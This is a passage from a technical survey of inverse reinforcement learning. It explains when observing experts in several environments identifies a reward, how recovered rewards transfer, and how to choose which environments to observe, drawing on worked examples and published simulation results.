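Another option is to observe several experts. This does not help in the two-room example, because each additional expert provides one log-odds and adds one unknown discount factor. In larger environments, an expert's policy provides |S|(|A| − 1) numbers and still adds only one unknown. According to Rawat and Rust, Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both the reward and the discount factors. However, people may not discount by a constant factor, in which case there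 is no single γ to find.

### Where patience and deadlines vary

The tests described above used simulated experts, and the researchers set their discount factors. In real data, discount factors may vary with interest rates. A firm that discounts future profits at an interest rate i has γ = 1/(1 + i), so the weight γ/(1 − γ) equals 1/i. If the rate rises from 5% to 10% a year, the weight on a permanent yearly income falls from 20 to 10. But interest rates often move together with prices and demand, and these can also change the firm's reward.

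Comparing patient people with impatient ones is riskier, since their rewards may also differ. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one expert while the environment changes and the reward stays the same. They give the examples of economics and finance, where conditions change constantly.

Deadlines offer a natural way to vary the horizon. Leases expire, workers approach retirement and companies announce when they will close a plant, so the observer can often tell how much time remains. The final reward is harder to establish. If buyers pay more for buses with new engines, the observer of the bus manager needs to know how much more. Similarly, records of a worker's earlier choices don't directly show how much the worker values their savings at retirement.

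## When a partly known reward still predicts behavior in a new environment

An observer can sometimes predict what an agent will do in a new environment without knowing its whole reward. In the two-room example, watching the agent with the doors in their original positions and then swapped determines the reward up to a constant and a bonus for being in S. Suppose new doors work at random, so that the left button leads to L 70% of the time and the right button 20% of the time. The agent still spends exactly one step in S, so the bonus doesn't affect its choice, and every reward that fits the two observations gives log-odds of 4.5 for pressing left. If the agent can return from L to S, however, the bonus does affect its choice, and the observer can't predict that choice from the two observations.

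### A test for prediction

Observing experts in two environments is enough to predict the expert's policy in a third if every reward that fits both experts leads to that policy. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when observing the expert in the third environment would not narrow the set of possible rewards further. Otherwise, some reward fits both experts but leads to a suboptimal policy in the third environment.

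Comparing the ranks of two matrices shows whether the condition holds. A change to the reward is invisible in an environment if it leaves the expert's policy there the same. If the changes invisible in both of the first two environments form a space of dimension k, the matrix from the rank condition has rank 2|S| − k. Adding the third environment gives a matrix of rank 3|S| − m, where m is the dimension of the space of changes invisible in all three. The third environment adds no information about the reward when m = k, that is, when the rank rises by exactly |S|.

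In the two-room example, |S| is 3, and the two arrangements of the doors give a rank of 4. Adding the random doors raises the rank to 7, so the prediction works. Adding the room with a way back to S instead raises the rank to 8, so the prediction can fail. The observer can make this comparison before watching anyone act, but must know the new environment's transition law and discount factor.

### The windy gridworld

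Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on a 10 × 10 grid with wind. Each of the 400 states combines one of the 100 squares with one of four wind directions. At every step, the wind pushes the agent one square downwind in addition to the agent's own move, and a new wind direction is drawn at random. The experts' environments differ only in the probabilities of the four directions.

Because the wind is exogenous, no number of experts identifies the reward up to a constant. Each of the first four experts still narrowed the set of possible rewards, but a fifth added nothing. The condition for prediction then held for other wind distributions. An agent trained on the recovered reward, under winds that none of the experts had faced, learned the policy that was optimal for the true reward.

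Rolland and colleagues conjecture that four experts were enough because there are four wind directions. A wind distribution is a list of four probabilities, and any such list is a weighted sum of four sufficiently different ones. The expected value of the next state under a fifth distribution is therefore the same weighted sum of its expected values under the first four, which suggests why a fifth expert is redundant. The experts' behavior also can't reveal shaping that depends only on the agent's square, because the wind probabilities don't affect where a given move in a given wind leads. Such shaping doesn't change behavior under a new wind distribution either, so leaving it undetermined doesn't harm the predictions.

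Similarly, in the investment model, the firm's behavior in the two environments that left much of its reward undetermined is enough to predict what it does when the standard deviation of the productivity shocks is 0.6.

### Predicting behavior under every nearby law

In the gridworld, only the wind probabilities changed, but an observer who does not know in advance how the environment will change needs a reward that transfers more widely. A set of transition laws is full-dimensional if it contains some law and every law sufficiently close to it. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that exact transfer to any full-dimensional set requires identifying the reward up to a constant.

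To see why, suppose that a change to the reward cannot be detected from behavior under a transition law T or under any law close to it. Under T, the change must have the form w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] for some function w. If we alter T for one action in one state by moving a little probability from next state i to next state j, the reward change is still undetectable, so it has the same form under the new law, with some function w′ in place of w.

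If there are at least two actions, every state still has an action whose transitions are unchanged. For these actions, w − w′ at the current state equals γ times its expected value at the next state. Since γ is below 1, w′ must equal w everywhere. The expected next value of w under the altered action must then be the same as before, which requires w(i) = w(j). The states i and j were arbitrary, so w is constant, and so is the change to the reward.

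This argument does not apply to the wind distributions because they are not a full-dimensional set. Changing how often the wind blows north alters the transitions from every state together in a fixed pattern, so it cannot change the outcome of one action alone.

### Two rewards that fit almost equally well

With a finite record, the observer knows the experts' policies only approximately. Even when the rank condition holds, a reward that fits the observed behavior with only a small error can predict behavior in a new environment very badly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an extreme two-state example, in which the opposite of the true reward fits nearly as well as the true one.

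The agent has two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and λ = 1. It earns 1 for each step in state 1 and nothing in state 0. The observer watches it under two transition laws and wants to predict its behavior under a third.

| Transition law | What happens next |
|---|---|
| First | The agent goes to state 0 with probability 75%, whatever it does |
| Second | The agent goes to state 0 with probability 25%, but one action in state 0 raises this by β |
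| New | From state 0 the agent can stay or move to state 1, which has no exit |

Under the first law, the agent cannot influence where it goes, so it chooses both actions equally often. It would do the same if its reward were −1 in state 1. Under the second law, it takes the action that makes state 0 more likely slightly less than half the time. If β = 0.01, the rate is 49.8%, compared with 50.2% for an agent with the negated reward.

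Suppose the observer knows everything about the reward except the payoff c in state 1. The log-odds of avoiding the action are about 0.009c. After 10,000 decisions in state 0, the estimated log-odds have a standard error of 0.02, so the estimate of c has a standard error of 2.2. The true value of c is 1, so the observer can hardly tell whether the agent likes or dislikes state 1. After a million decisions, the standard error of the estimate of c would be 0.22.

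Under the new law, the sign of c decides nearly everything. An agent with the true reward that starts in state 0 stays there on 21% of steps and soon leaves for good. With the negated reward it stays on 96% of steps. Averaged over the two possible starting states, the best policy is worth 16.2 in total, counting the bonuses for randomness, and the policy learned from the negated reward is worth 11.4. The difference is the loss of 4.81 that the paper reports. (Its printed formula for the new law puts the choice in state 1 instead, which would give a loss of only about 1.1.)

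### Angles between environments

The rank condition either holds or fails, so it doesn't show that the first two laws are nearly useless as a pair. The same paper replaces it with a measure of how different the environments are. The changes to the reward that leave behavior in an environment unchanged form a subspace of |S| dimensions. If the subspaces of two environments point in nearly the same directions, a change that has no effect on behavior in one has almost none in the other.

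Principal angles measure this. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on, up to |S| angles. The first angle is always zero because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behavior in any environment, so both subspaces contain that direction. The second angle is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds, and a larger angle means it holds by a wider margin.

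In the two-state example, each environment has only one invisible direction besides the constant. Under the first law, this direction separates the true reward from its negative. The invisible direction under the second law is about 0.64β radians away from the first, or 0.37 degrees when β = 0.01. Under the new law, it is 49 degrees away from the first, so an error that the first two experts cannot reveal becomes visible in the new environment.

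The main theorem turns the angle into a guarantee. Suppose that the recovered reward makes both observed experts nearly optimal, with a loss of at most ε̂ in each environment. Then, under any transition law, the policy optimal for the recovered reward loses at most

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

when judged by the true reward. Here θ₂ is the second principal angle, and η and σ are positive constants that depend on the regularizer, the discount factor and the size of the rewards.

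In the proof, let δ be the distance between the true and the recovered reward, ignoring any part of the difference that is invisible in a given environment. The loss from confusing the two rewards in that environment lies between σδ²/2 and δ²/(2η). If the loss is at most ε̂ for both experts, then δ is at most √(2ε̂/σ) in both environments, so the error in the reward lies in a narrow band around each of the two subspaces. The closer these bands are to parallel, the farther their overlap extends from the center. The farthest point of the overlap is √(2ε̂/σ)/sin(θ₂/2) from the center, up to constants. Substituting this distance for δ in the upper bound δ²/(2η) gives the theorem.

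The factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is 4 when the angle is 60 degrees and about 100,000 when it is 0.37 degrees. Other constants in the bound can be much larger. For the Shannon entropy, the bound contains the factor |A|^(2+H) exp(2RH/λ), where R is the largest possible reward and H = 1/(1 − γ). With two actions, γ = 0.9, R = 1 and λ = 1, this factor is about 2 trillion. The Tsallis entropy avoids the exponential dependence on H. With either entropy, the bound grows as λ falls, because a nearly deterministic expert reveals little about the strength of its preferences. The theorem covers the worst case, and the paper does not establish when smaller constants are possible. The theorem shows that some degree of accuracy suffices for transfer to every law, but the accuracy it requires is far beyond what most real datasets can provide.

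### Transfer from a single environment

Even a single expert supports approximate predictions under similar laws, provided that rewards cannot be arbitrarily large. If D is the largest distance between any two rewards that the observer considers possible, the loss under a new law is at most

(2/η) max(2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max),

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old law and the new one. The first term shrinks as the record grows. The second stays the same however much the observer learns about the expert's policy, because it comes from rewards that fit the behavior perfectly.

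This result is compatible with the one on full-dimensional sets, which concerns exact transfer. A reward learned from one expert cannot transfer exactly to every nearby law, but its loss under those laws is small. The sine of θ_max is at most γ/(1 − γ) times √(|S|/|A|) times the distance between the two laws in spectral norm. The first factor is 9 when γ = 0.9, and the second grows with the number of states, so when the agent is patient or the state space is large, the bound is small only if the laws are very close together.

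A reward learned in one environment transfers well to another with similar transition laws. Observing experts in both is a poor way to identify the reward, though, because the second expert's behavior reveals little that the first's did not.

### How much data the observer needs

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also gives an algorithm for finding a reward that fits several experts. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary reward and computes the soft-optimal policy for it in each environment. It then compares how often this policy and the expert use each action in each state. It lowers the reward where the policy exceeds the expert, raises it where the policy falls short, and repeats. With K experts, K/ε̂² demonstrations of each, up to constant and logarithmic factors, are enough to bring every expert's loss down to ε̂ with high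 probability.

Together with the main theorem, this implies that similar environments require many more demonstrations for the same guarantee. When the angle θ₂ is small, halving it means ε̂ must be four times smaller, which requires 16 times as many demonstrations.

The researchers ran the algorithm on a different windy gridworld, with a fixed wind direction. The agent moves as intended, but with probability β the wind pushes it one step further. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, with β ranging from 0.01 to 1, and the observer received between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. They then tested the recovered reward under a south wind and in a windless grid where each action had the effect of another. Stronger winds made the second principal angle larger. As the theorem predicts, larger angles brought the recovered reward closer to the true one, up to a constant,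 and reduced the loss in both new environments.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2026 that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the problem has a fixed number of steps, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed trajectories. Earlier guarantees for IRL fell only in proportion to 1/√n. They also proved that when transitions are deterministic and the expert is soft-optimal for such a reward, no method can do better than 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, even if the observer already knows the weights to within a small neighborhood. The expert's loss ε̂ under the recovered reward also falls as 1/n. If the same rate holds in every environment, halving a small angle requires four times as many demonstrations instead of 16 times as many.

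Some parts of the reward can remain hard to learn despite the faster rate. The proof weights the error in each direction by how strongly that direction affects the expert's behavior, so the weighted error can be small even when the estimate is far off in a direction that hardly affects behavior. In the two-state example, the squared standard error of the payoff c is about 4.9/(β²n), where n is the number of decisions in state 0. This falls as 1/n, but with β = 0.01 it takes about 49,000 decisions to bring the standard error down to 1.

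### More than two environments

With more than two experts, the angle theorem still uses only the pair of environments with the largest second principal angle, so it can miss information that comes from combining three or more. In the two-room example, the original doors, the swapped doors and the room with a way back together identify the reward up to a constant, but no two of them do. The second principal angle is therefore zero for every pair, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

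Villin and colleagues combine the information from all the observed environments, assuming the reward's features are known. Their bound on the loss in a new environment has two terms. The first shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The second is a bias from combinations of the feature weights that none of the observed environments reveal, and its size depends on how strongly behavior in the new environment responds to those combinations. Only a different set of observed environments can reduce this bias.

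They simulated sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, gave each method 100 demonstrations, and tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss for three of the methods. In the uniformly diverse sets, a reward learned in any one environment transferred poorly to all the others. In the unevenly diverse sets, it transferred well between some pairs of environments and poorly between others.

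| Method | Uniformly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, ten environments in turn | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| IRL, one environment | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Behavioral cloning, one environment | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Inferring a reward from a single environment gave worse results than copying the policy, in both the uniformly diverse and the unevenly diverse sets of environments. Spreading the same number of demonstrations over ten environments cut the loss by more than 80% in the uniformly diverse sets. In the unevenly diverse sets, this was only slightly better than copying the policy, and a method that actively chose the environments did better.

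### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Sometimes the observer has to act in a new environment before the data identify the reward. Most IRL methods pick one of the rewards that fit the data and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this choice is unjustified and that these methods don't estimate how much harm a wrong choice could do. They propose choosing the policy whose worst loss over all the fitting rewards is smallest. They call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task at hand.

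In the two-room example, suppose the observer has watched the agent only with the original doors and knows that the true reward is A, B or a weighted average of the two. The doors are then swapped, and the observer must program a machine to press a button on the agent's behalf. Pressing left loses 9 if the true reward is A, and pressing right loses 9 if it is B. A machine that presses left with probability ½ loses at most 4.5, and no other rule guarantees a smaller loss, so the uninformativeness of the first observation is 4.5. Watching the agent once with the doors swapped would reduce the uninformativeness to zero, since the bonus for being in S does not affect this choice.

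When the task is to report a reward instead of a policy, the robust choice is the center of the smallest ball containing every reward that fits the observed behavior. Under some measures of distance between rewards, this center may not fit the behavior, just as the center of a ring is not on the ring.

A worst-case rule can be too cautious and hard to compute. An alternative is to minimize the average loss over the rewards that fit the observed behavior. For each reward, the loss is the best achievable return minus the chosen policy's return. The best achievable return does not depend on the chosen policy, and the policy's return is linear in the reward, so the policy that is optimal for the average reward, or centroid, minimizes the average loss.

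The centroid, or average of the rewards that fit the behavior, depends on how one weights those rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally favors some policies over others before the observer has seen any behavior. They remove this bias by bounding the value function and the advantages instead of the reward. For a soft-optimal expert, the fitting rewards are then λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)], with each v(s) distributed uniformly between −C and C. The average of v is zero, so the centroid is λ log π(a|s).

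The centroid is the reward made from the policy alone. An observer can estimate it from action frequencies without knowing the transition law, but it never predicts a change in behavior. In the two-room example with the doors swapped, a machine that optimizes the centroid presses left, and loses 9 if A is the true reward. If the observer had instead given equal weight to all the rewards between A and B, the average reward would have made the two buttons equally good. Averaging therefore still requires an assumption about which rewards are likely.

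The simulations in the same paper show the same tendency. Lazzati and Metelli used a grid where the expert moves right for a few steps and then stops. In the new environment, they reversed the effects of the arrow actions. The agent trained on the centroid still repeated the expert's actions as far as it could in the squares the expert had visited. This is correct if the expert cared which actions it took, but not if it wanted to reach the square where it stopped.

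Economists usually solve this problem by assuming the value of part of the reward. In a medical application, for example, the assumption might be that giving no treatment has a reward of zero in every state. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from such an assumption, which they call an anchor, and study how errors in the recovered reward affect decisions in the new environment.

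The obvious procedure is to estimate the reward in the old environment, then find the best policy for it in the new one. The second step treats any fitting error left over from the first as part of the reward. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together. Near the solution, this adds a correction to the new environment's equations that cancels the leftover fitting error to first order. Both procedures give the same answer with unlimited data, and neither removes errors in the estimated transition law.

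They compared the two procedures in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 combinations of treatments. The old and new environments differed in their dynamics, discount factor and weight on randomness. The observer had 2,500 episodes of expert treatment from the old environment and 25,000 episodes of ordinary data from the new one. With a low weight on randomness in the new environment, solving the equations together cut the mean squared error in the state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss of the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. A variant that added a joint correction to the two-stage solution had the same loss, although its error in the reward was almost four times as large. Ranking methods by the accuracy of their rewards can therefore give very different results from ranking them by the decisions that follow.

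More accurate estimation cannot correct a wrong anchor. An observer who wrongly assumed that the bus manager's repairs were free would mispredict his response to refurbished engines, no matter how long they had recorded his behavior.

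## Choosing which environments to observe

An observer who can choose the environments may need far fewer demonstrations. For example, a psychologist can decide where to put the walls of a mouse's maze, and a robotics lab can change the weight or friction of the objects that a person moves. Making such changes is often easier than getting another demonstration from the expert.

Earlier active learning methods for IRL mostly kept the environment fixed and asked the expert for demonstrations in particular states. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) point out in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this mainly reduces uncertainty about the expert's policy. To separate rewards that fit the policy equally well, the observer has to change the environment and choose which change to make.

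### Pricing states with gambles

Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can set any transition law. The expert is strictly optimal, its reward depends only on the state, and the experimenter sees its full policy in every environment. Their method uses two actions and has two stages.

The first stage finds the best and worst states. The experimenter arranges the states in pairs, so that in each state one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to the partner state. An agent that stays in s instead of moving to s′ shows that r(s) ≥ r(s′), whatever its discount factor. Each experiment compares all the pairs at once, which halves the number of candidates. With 100 states, the candidates for the best state fall to 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1, which takes seven experiments. Finding the worst state takes at most seven more.

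In the second stage, the agent cannot leave the best and worst states. In every other state, it can stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p. If the worst state is worth 0 per step and the best is worth 1, the gamble is worth p per step on average. The agent's choice therefore shows whether the state's reward, r(s), is above or below p, and the experimenter can narrow down r(s) by halving the range of possible values with each experiment. For a state worth 0.3, the experiments go as follows.

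| Experiment | Chance of the best state | Agent's choice | Remaining range for r(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Gamble | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 25% | Stay | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 37.5% | Gamble | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 31.25% | Gamble | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 5 | 28.1% | Stay | 0.281 to 0.3125 |
| 6 | 29.7% | Stay | 0.297 to 0.3125 |

The midpoint of the last range is within 0.01 of the true value. Every state has its own gamble, so the same six experiments estimate the values of all 98 remaining states. The procedure takes at most 20 experiments for 100 states and at most 46 for a million. The number of experiments grows as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the precision.

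With these gambles, the experimenter can measure how large the rewards are, even though the agent is strictly optimal, by adjusting the odds until the agent changes its choice. Only the representational ambiguity remains. But few real experimenters can arrange for an agent to get from any state to its favorite one in a single step, and Amin and Singh call the assumption unrealistic.

### Choosing from a limited menu

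More often, the experimenter has a fixed set of environments to choose from. Each policy observed in one of them rules out part of the feasible reward set, and Amin and Singh measure progress by the volume ruled out. For each environment, their greedy rule computes the smallest volume that the agent's behavior there could remove, given the rewards still possible. It then selects the environment for which this minimum is largest.

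The rule comes with a guarantee. Let OPT be the largest volume that any strategy can be sure of removing with n experiments. The greedy rule removes at least OPT − ε within

n ln(OPT/ε)

experiments. The proof uses the fact that an experiment never removes more volume later in the sequence than it would have removed earlier. It follows that some environment is always sure to close at least 1/n of the remaining gap to OPT, so after B experiments the gap is at most OPT · exp(−B/n). To come within 1% of what the best strategy guarantees with 10 experiments, the greedy rule needs about 46.

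Volume is a crude measure of uncertainty when there are many states. Shortening every side of a 100-dimensional cube by 4.5% removes 99% of its volume but leaves each individual reward almost as uncertain as before. The guarantee alone therefore doesn't show that the rule finds the reward.

Amin and Singh tested this on the 10 × 10 grids described earlier, where the experimenter could only build walls. With a single maze, the error in the worst square was above 5. It fell to 0.97 with 25 randomly generated mazes and to 0.27 with 25 chosen by the greedy rule. Sixteen mazes chosen by the greedy rule were enough to match the 25 random ones.

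An error of 0.97 is nearly as large as a minor reward, so a square worth 1 could still appear worthless after the random mazes. The error with random mazes also seemed to have stopped falling, perhaps because typical ones provided no new information. The greedy rule did well even though the program only approximated it, by comparing ten candidate mazes per round and estimating volumes from 1,000 sampled rewards.

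### Adding known rewards

An experimenter can also change the reward for the task. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), a person brings the same unknown reward to every task, and each task adds a known reward. For example, a driver who is parking gets a known reward for getting into the space, but also cares about not boxing in the neighbors, which is harder to write down as a reward.

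If the learner can choose the tasks by adding a known reward to the person's unknown one, it needs only one transition law. In each state, the person can stay or move to a reference state that has no exit and a total reward of zero. Staying shows that the sum of the unknown and known rewards is at least zero, and leaving shows that it is at most zero. By varying the known reward, the learner can halve the range of possible values for every state with each demonstration. If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are.

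The bus manager shows how this works without any change to the engines. Suppose he is strictly optimal, fresh engines cost nothing to run, and the observer wants to know the replacement cost k and the monthly repair cost m. His usual behavior shows only that 0 ≤ k ≤ 1.9m. Now let the company add a surcharge c to every replacement, with a negative c meaning a subsidy. He will keep fresh engines and replace worn ones as long as

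0 ≤ k + c ≤ 1.9m.

The observer tries different amounts and finds that the manager stops replacing worn engines when the surcharge passes 0.8, and starts replacing fresh ones when the subsidy passes 3. Therefore k = 3 and 1.9m = 3.8, so m = 2. The observer has also learned the scale of the costs, because the manager weighed them against known sums. This works only if the manager cares about the company's surcharge exactly as much as about an equal cost of his own.

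Amin and colleagues also consider a learner with no say in the tasks, which may come from an adversary. For each task the learner proposes a policy, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy falls short by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true reward and acts on the reward at its center. Each mistake shows that the true reward lies on one side of a plane through the center. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. With d unknown numbers, this divides the volume by at least exp(1/(2(d + 1))), and since the volume cannot fall below that of a ball of radius ε/4, the learner makes at most

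2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,065, even over millions of tasks. The number of mistakes that no algorithm can avoid grows as d log(1/ε). It depends on d because an adversary can ask about one unknown number at a time, whereas a learner who chooses the tasks can ask about all of them together.

A learner that makes few mistakes does not necessarily know the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, without learning anything more about the reward. Its estimate is guaranteed to be within ε of the true reward only once no possible task could cause another mistake.

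### Looking for the environment where the estimate would fail

A rule based on volume may waste demonstrations on parts of the reward that never affect a decision. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead choose environments by the losses that uncertainty about the reward could cause. They keep a probability distribution over rewards and, for each environment, find the policy with the smallest expected loss under this distribution. They then observe the expert in the environment where that smallest loss is largest.

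Suppose the observer of the two-room agent considers rewards A and B equally likely. With the original doors, both rewards favor the left button, so pressing left has an expected loss of zero. With the doors swapped, the expected loss is 4.5 whichever button the observer chooses. The rule therefore selects the swapped doors. If the expected loss is zero in every available environment, the average of the remaining rewards gives an optimal policy in each of those environments, so the observer can stop.

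Kleine Buening and colleagues demonstrated the rule in a maze with three goals worth 1 each and lava squares worth −1. The learner could move the walls and saw two demonstrations per maze. After three mazes, it had found all three goals and most of the lava. Watching the expert in one fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal, because the expert had no reason to go to the others. The learner also missed some goals when the three mazes were random.

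They then tested the methods on a continuous maze and three simulated robots. Computing a full probability distribution is impractical for these tasks, so they instead used a collection of rewards, each learned in a different environment by an adversarial method. Every method received 50 demonstrations. The table shows average performance in ten new environments with different walls, gravity or body features, on a scale where random behavior scores 0 and the expert 100.

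| Training | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| IRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| IRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Behavioral cloning, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

In every column, observing several environments gave better results than observing one. The evidence that choosing the environments works better than picking them at random is weaker. Random environments did slightly better for two of the robots, and none of the differences between chosen and random environments exceeds about one and a half standard errors. Transfer also doesn't always require a reward. For the Swimmer, the changes hardly affected how the robot should move, and a copy of the policy did better than every learned reward.

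More demonstrations from one environment did not make up for the lack of variety. In the continuous maze, the reward learned from a single environment barely improved with more demonstrations, while the reward learned from chosen environments improved steadily up to about 25 demonstrations.

### Information as curvature

Kleine Buening and colleagues did not prove how many demonstrations their rule needs. Villin and colleagues prove such a result for a soft-optimal expert whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. They first measure how much an environment can reveal about the weights.

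The expert's optimal value, including the bonuses for randomness, is a function of the weights. Its first derivative with respect to a weight is the total amount of the corresponding feature that the expert expects to collect, so the second derivatives measure how much this amount changes when the weights change. If the value function curves sharply in some direction, a small change of the weights in that direction noticeably alters the expert's behavior, and a few demonstrations are enough to estimate the weights along it. If the curvature is zero, demonstrations in that environment don't reveal the change. Villin and colleagues call the matrix of second derivatives the information that an environment provides.

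In the two-room example, let x again be the left button's advantage in immediate reward and y the advantage of a step in L. The value of being in S minus the value of pressing right is log(1 + exp(x + 9y)). If p is the probability of pressing left, its second derivatives are p(1 − p) times the following entries.

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 81 |

Moving from reward A to reward B raises x by 9 and lowers y by 1, which leaves x + 9y unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero. Swapping the doors makes the two nines in the matrix negative. Adding the matrices for both arrangements cancels the nines, and no direction with zero curvature remains.

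The factor p(1 − p) also matters. It is larger when the decision is closer, so close decisions show the strength of a preference better than obvious ones. Under reward A with the original doors, it is only 0.00012, because the agent almost never presses the other button. With the random doors described earlier, the log-odds of pressing left are 4.5 and p(1 − p) is 0.011. If x is known, one press with the random doors gives about 22 times as much information about y as one with the original doors.

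But the observer already needs a rough idea of the reward to know which decisions are close. Villin and colleagues therefore split the procedure into two phases. During the warm-up, the observer observes the environments in turn. Once the estimated weights are reliable, the active phase begins, and the observer uses the weights to compute how much information each environment would provide.

In the active phase, the rule finds the direction in each environment with the largest ratio of new information to information already collected, then selects the environment where that ratio is highest. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the loss from using the current reward in an environment is at most its largest ratio times d*/m, where m is the number of demonstrations per round and d* is an effective number of weights. The rule therefore selects the environment where the current reward has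 the weakest guarantee of transfer.

After n rounds in total, the loss in every environment on the menu is at most of order

d* d_U/(nm),

again ignoring logarithms. Here d_U is the number of independent combinations of weights that the menu can reveal. The size of the menu affects only the length of the warm-up. For an observer who keeps taking the environments in turn, the guarantee contains the number of environments in place of d_U. If only one environment out of 1,000 reveals anything new, such an observer spends 999 of every 1,000 demonstrations on the others.

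Environments outside the menu may depend on combinations of weights that no environment on it reveals, which adds the bias mentioned earlier. This bias is at most proportional to the curvature in those hidden directions times the square of the largest weights the observer considers possible. In the two-room example, an observer whose menu contains only original, swapped and random doors cannot learn the bonus for being in S from any number of demonstrations. But the observer can compute the hidden directions before seeing any demonstrations and look for a better menu.

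### Tests of the two-phase method

Villin and colleagues compared ways of choosing environments on the random problems described earlier, using 100 demonstrations and menus of ten environments. The table shows the worst loss over 1,000 new transition laws.

| Method | Uniformly diverse menu | Unevenly diverse menu |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 0.029 | 0.136 |
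| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Environments in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |

When the menu of environments was uniformly diverse, the order of observation hardly mattered. The average second principal angle between these environments was only 0.03 radians, so a typical pair would have constrained part of the reward only weakly, but all ten together left little of the reward undetermined. When the menu was unevenly diverse, choosing environments actively from the start cut the worst loss by about a third compared with observing them in turn. The active method concentrated on environments whose rewards transferred well to others and on the one least like the rest.

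The advantage was greater in a set of 100 mazes on a 7 × 7 grid, where the expert earned between 0 and 1 for waiting at each of three goals. Active choice from the start reached the same loss after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. The version that used a third of the budget for a warm-up caught up after about 60.

In these tests, a longer warm-up increased the final loss on the unevenly diverse menus, although a warm-up of one third of the run added only about 15%. With the settings used here, the proof would require a warm-up of millions of rounds, so its guarantee doesn't apply to runs of 100. The evidence that the method works in practice comes only from the simulations, which used small environments and experts that were exactly soft-optimal.

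Some observers must choose all the environments before seeing any behavior. Villin and colleagues offer them a version of the active rule that computes the information as if every weight were zero, which makes the expert act at random. This version did nearly as well as the active rule on the random problems. In the mazes it did worse than taking the environments in turn, probably because random behavior doesn't predict well the close decisions of an expert with three goals.

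### What an unsolvable maze reveals

In about a third of the 100 mazes, walls cut the expert off from every goal. The active rule of Villin and colleagues often selected these mazes, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that such mazes yield no information and counted them as a drawback of random design.

If a soft-optimal expert cannot reach a goal and every reachable square is worth the same, it chooses all five actions equally often. Even a small difference in value would visibly change its behavior. With the λ of 0.05 used in the experiments, if one action were worth 0.1 more than another, the expert would choose the better one 88% of the time when comparing just those two. Aimless wandering is therefore good evidence that the reachable squares are all worth the same. In a solvable maze, the expert heads for a goal and reveals much less about the squares it passes.

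The curvature, p(1 − p), is largest when the expert is indifferent. An unsolvable maze with many open squares lets the observer rule out rewards across most of the grid at once, so the observer then needs the solvable mazes only to learn how much the goals are worth. A strictly optimal expert would not provide this evidence, because it may do anything when all actions are equally good, including walking straight to a corner that has no reward.

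### Teaching a known reward

A teacher who already knows the reward can choose environments to convey it to a learner. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this problem for four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons of two paths, corrections of a path, and emergency stops. Each piece of feedback shows that one path is at least as good as another. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this gives a linear inequality on the weights.

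They prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. If two paths in a second environment have feature totals whose difference is not a linear combination of the differences between paths in the first, then some wrong reward agrees with all feedback from the first environment and contradicts some from the second. Such a reward can be constructed by adding to the true weights a large enough change that is perpendicular to every difference in the first environment. In the two-room example with the original doors, an agent that starts in S can follow only two paths, which differ by x + 9y, and ranking them any number of times cannot distinguish reward A from reward B.

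The proposed teaching method lists every inequality that feedback in the training environments could produce. It repeatedly adds the environment that covers the most remaining inequalities, until the chosen environments cover the whole list. It then selects pieces of feedback from those environments in the same way.

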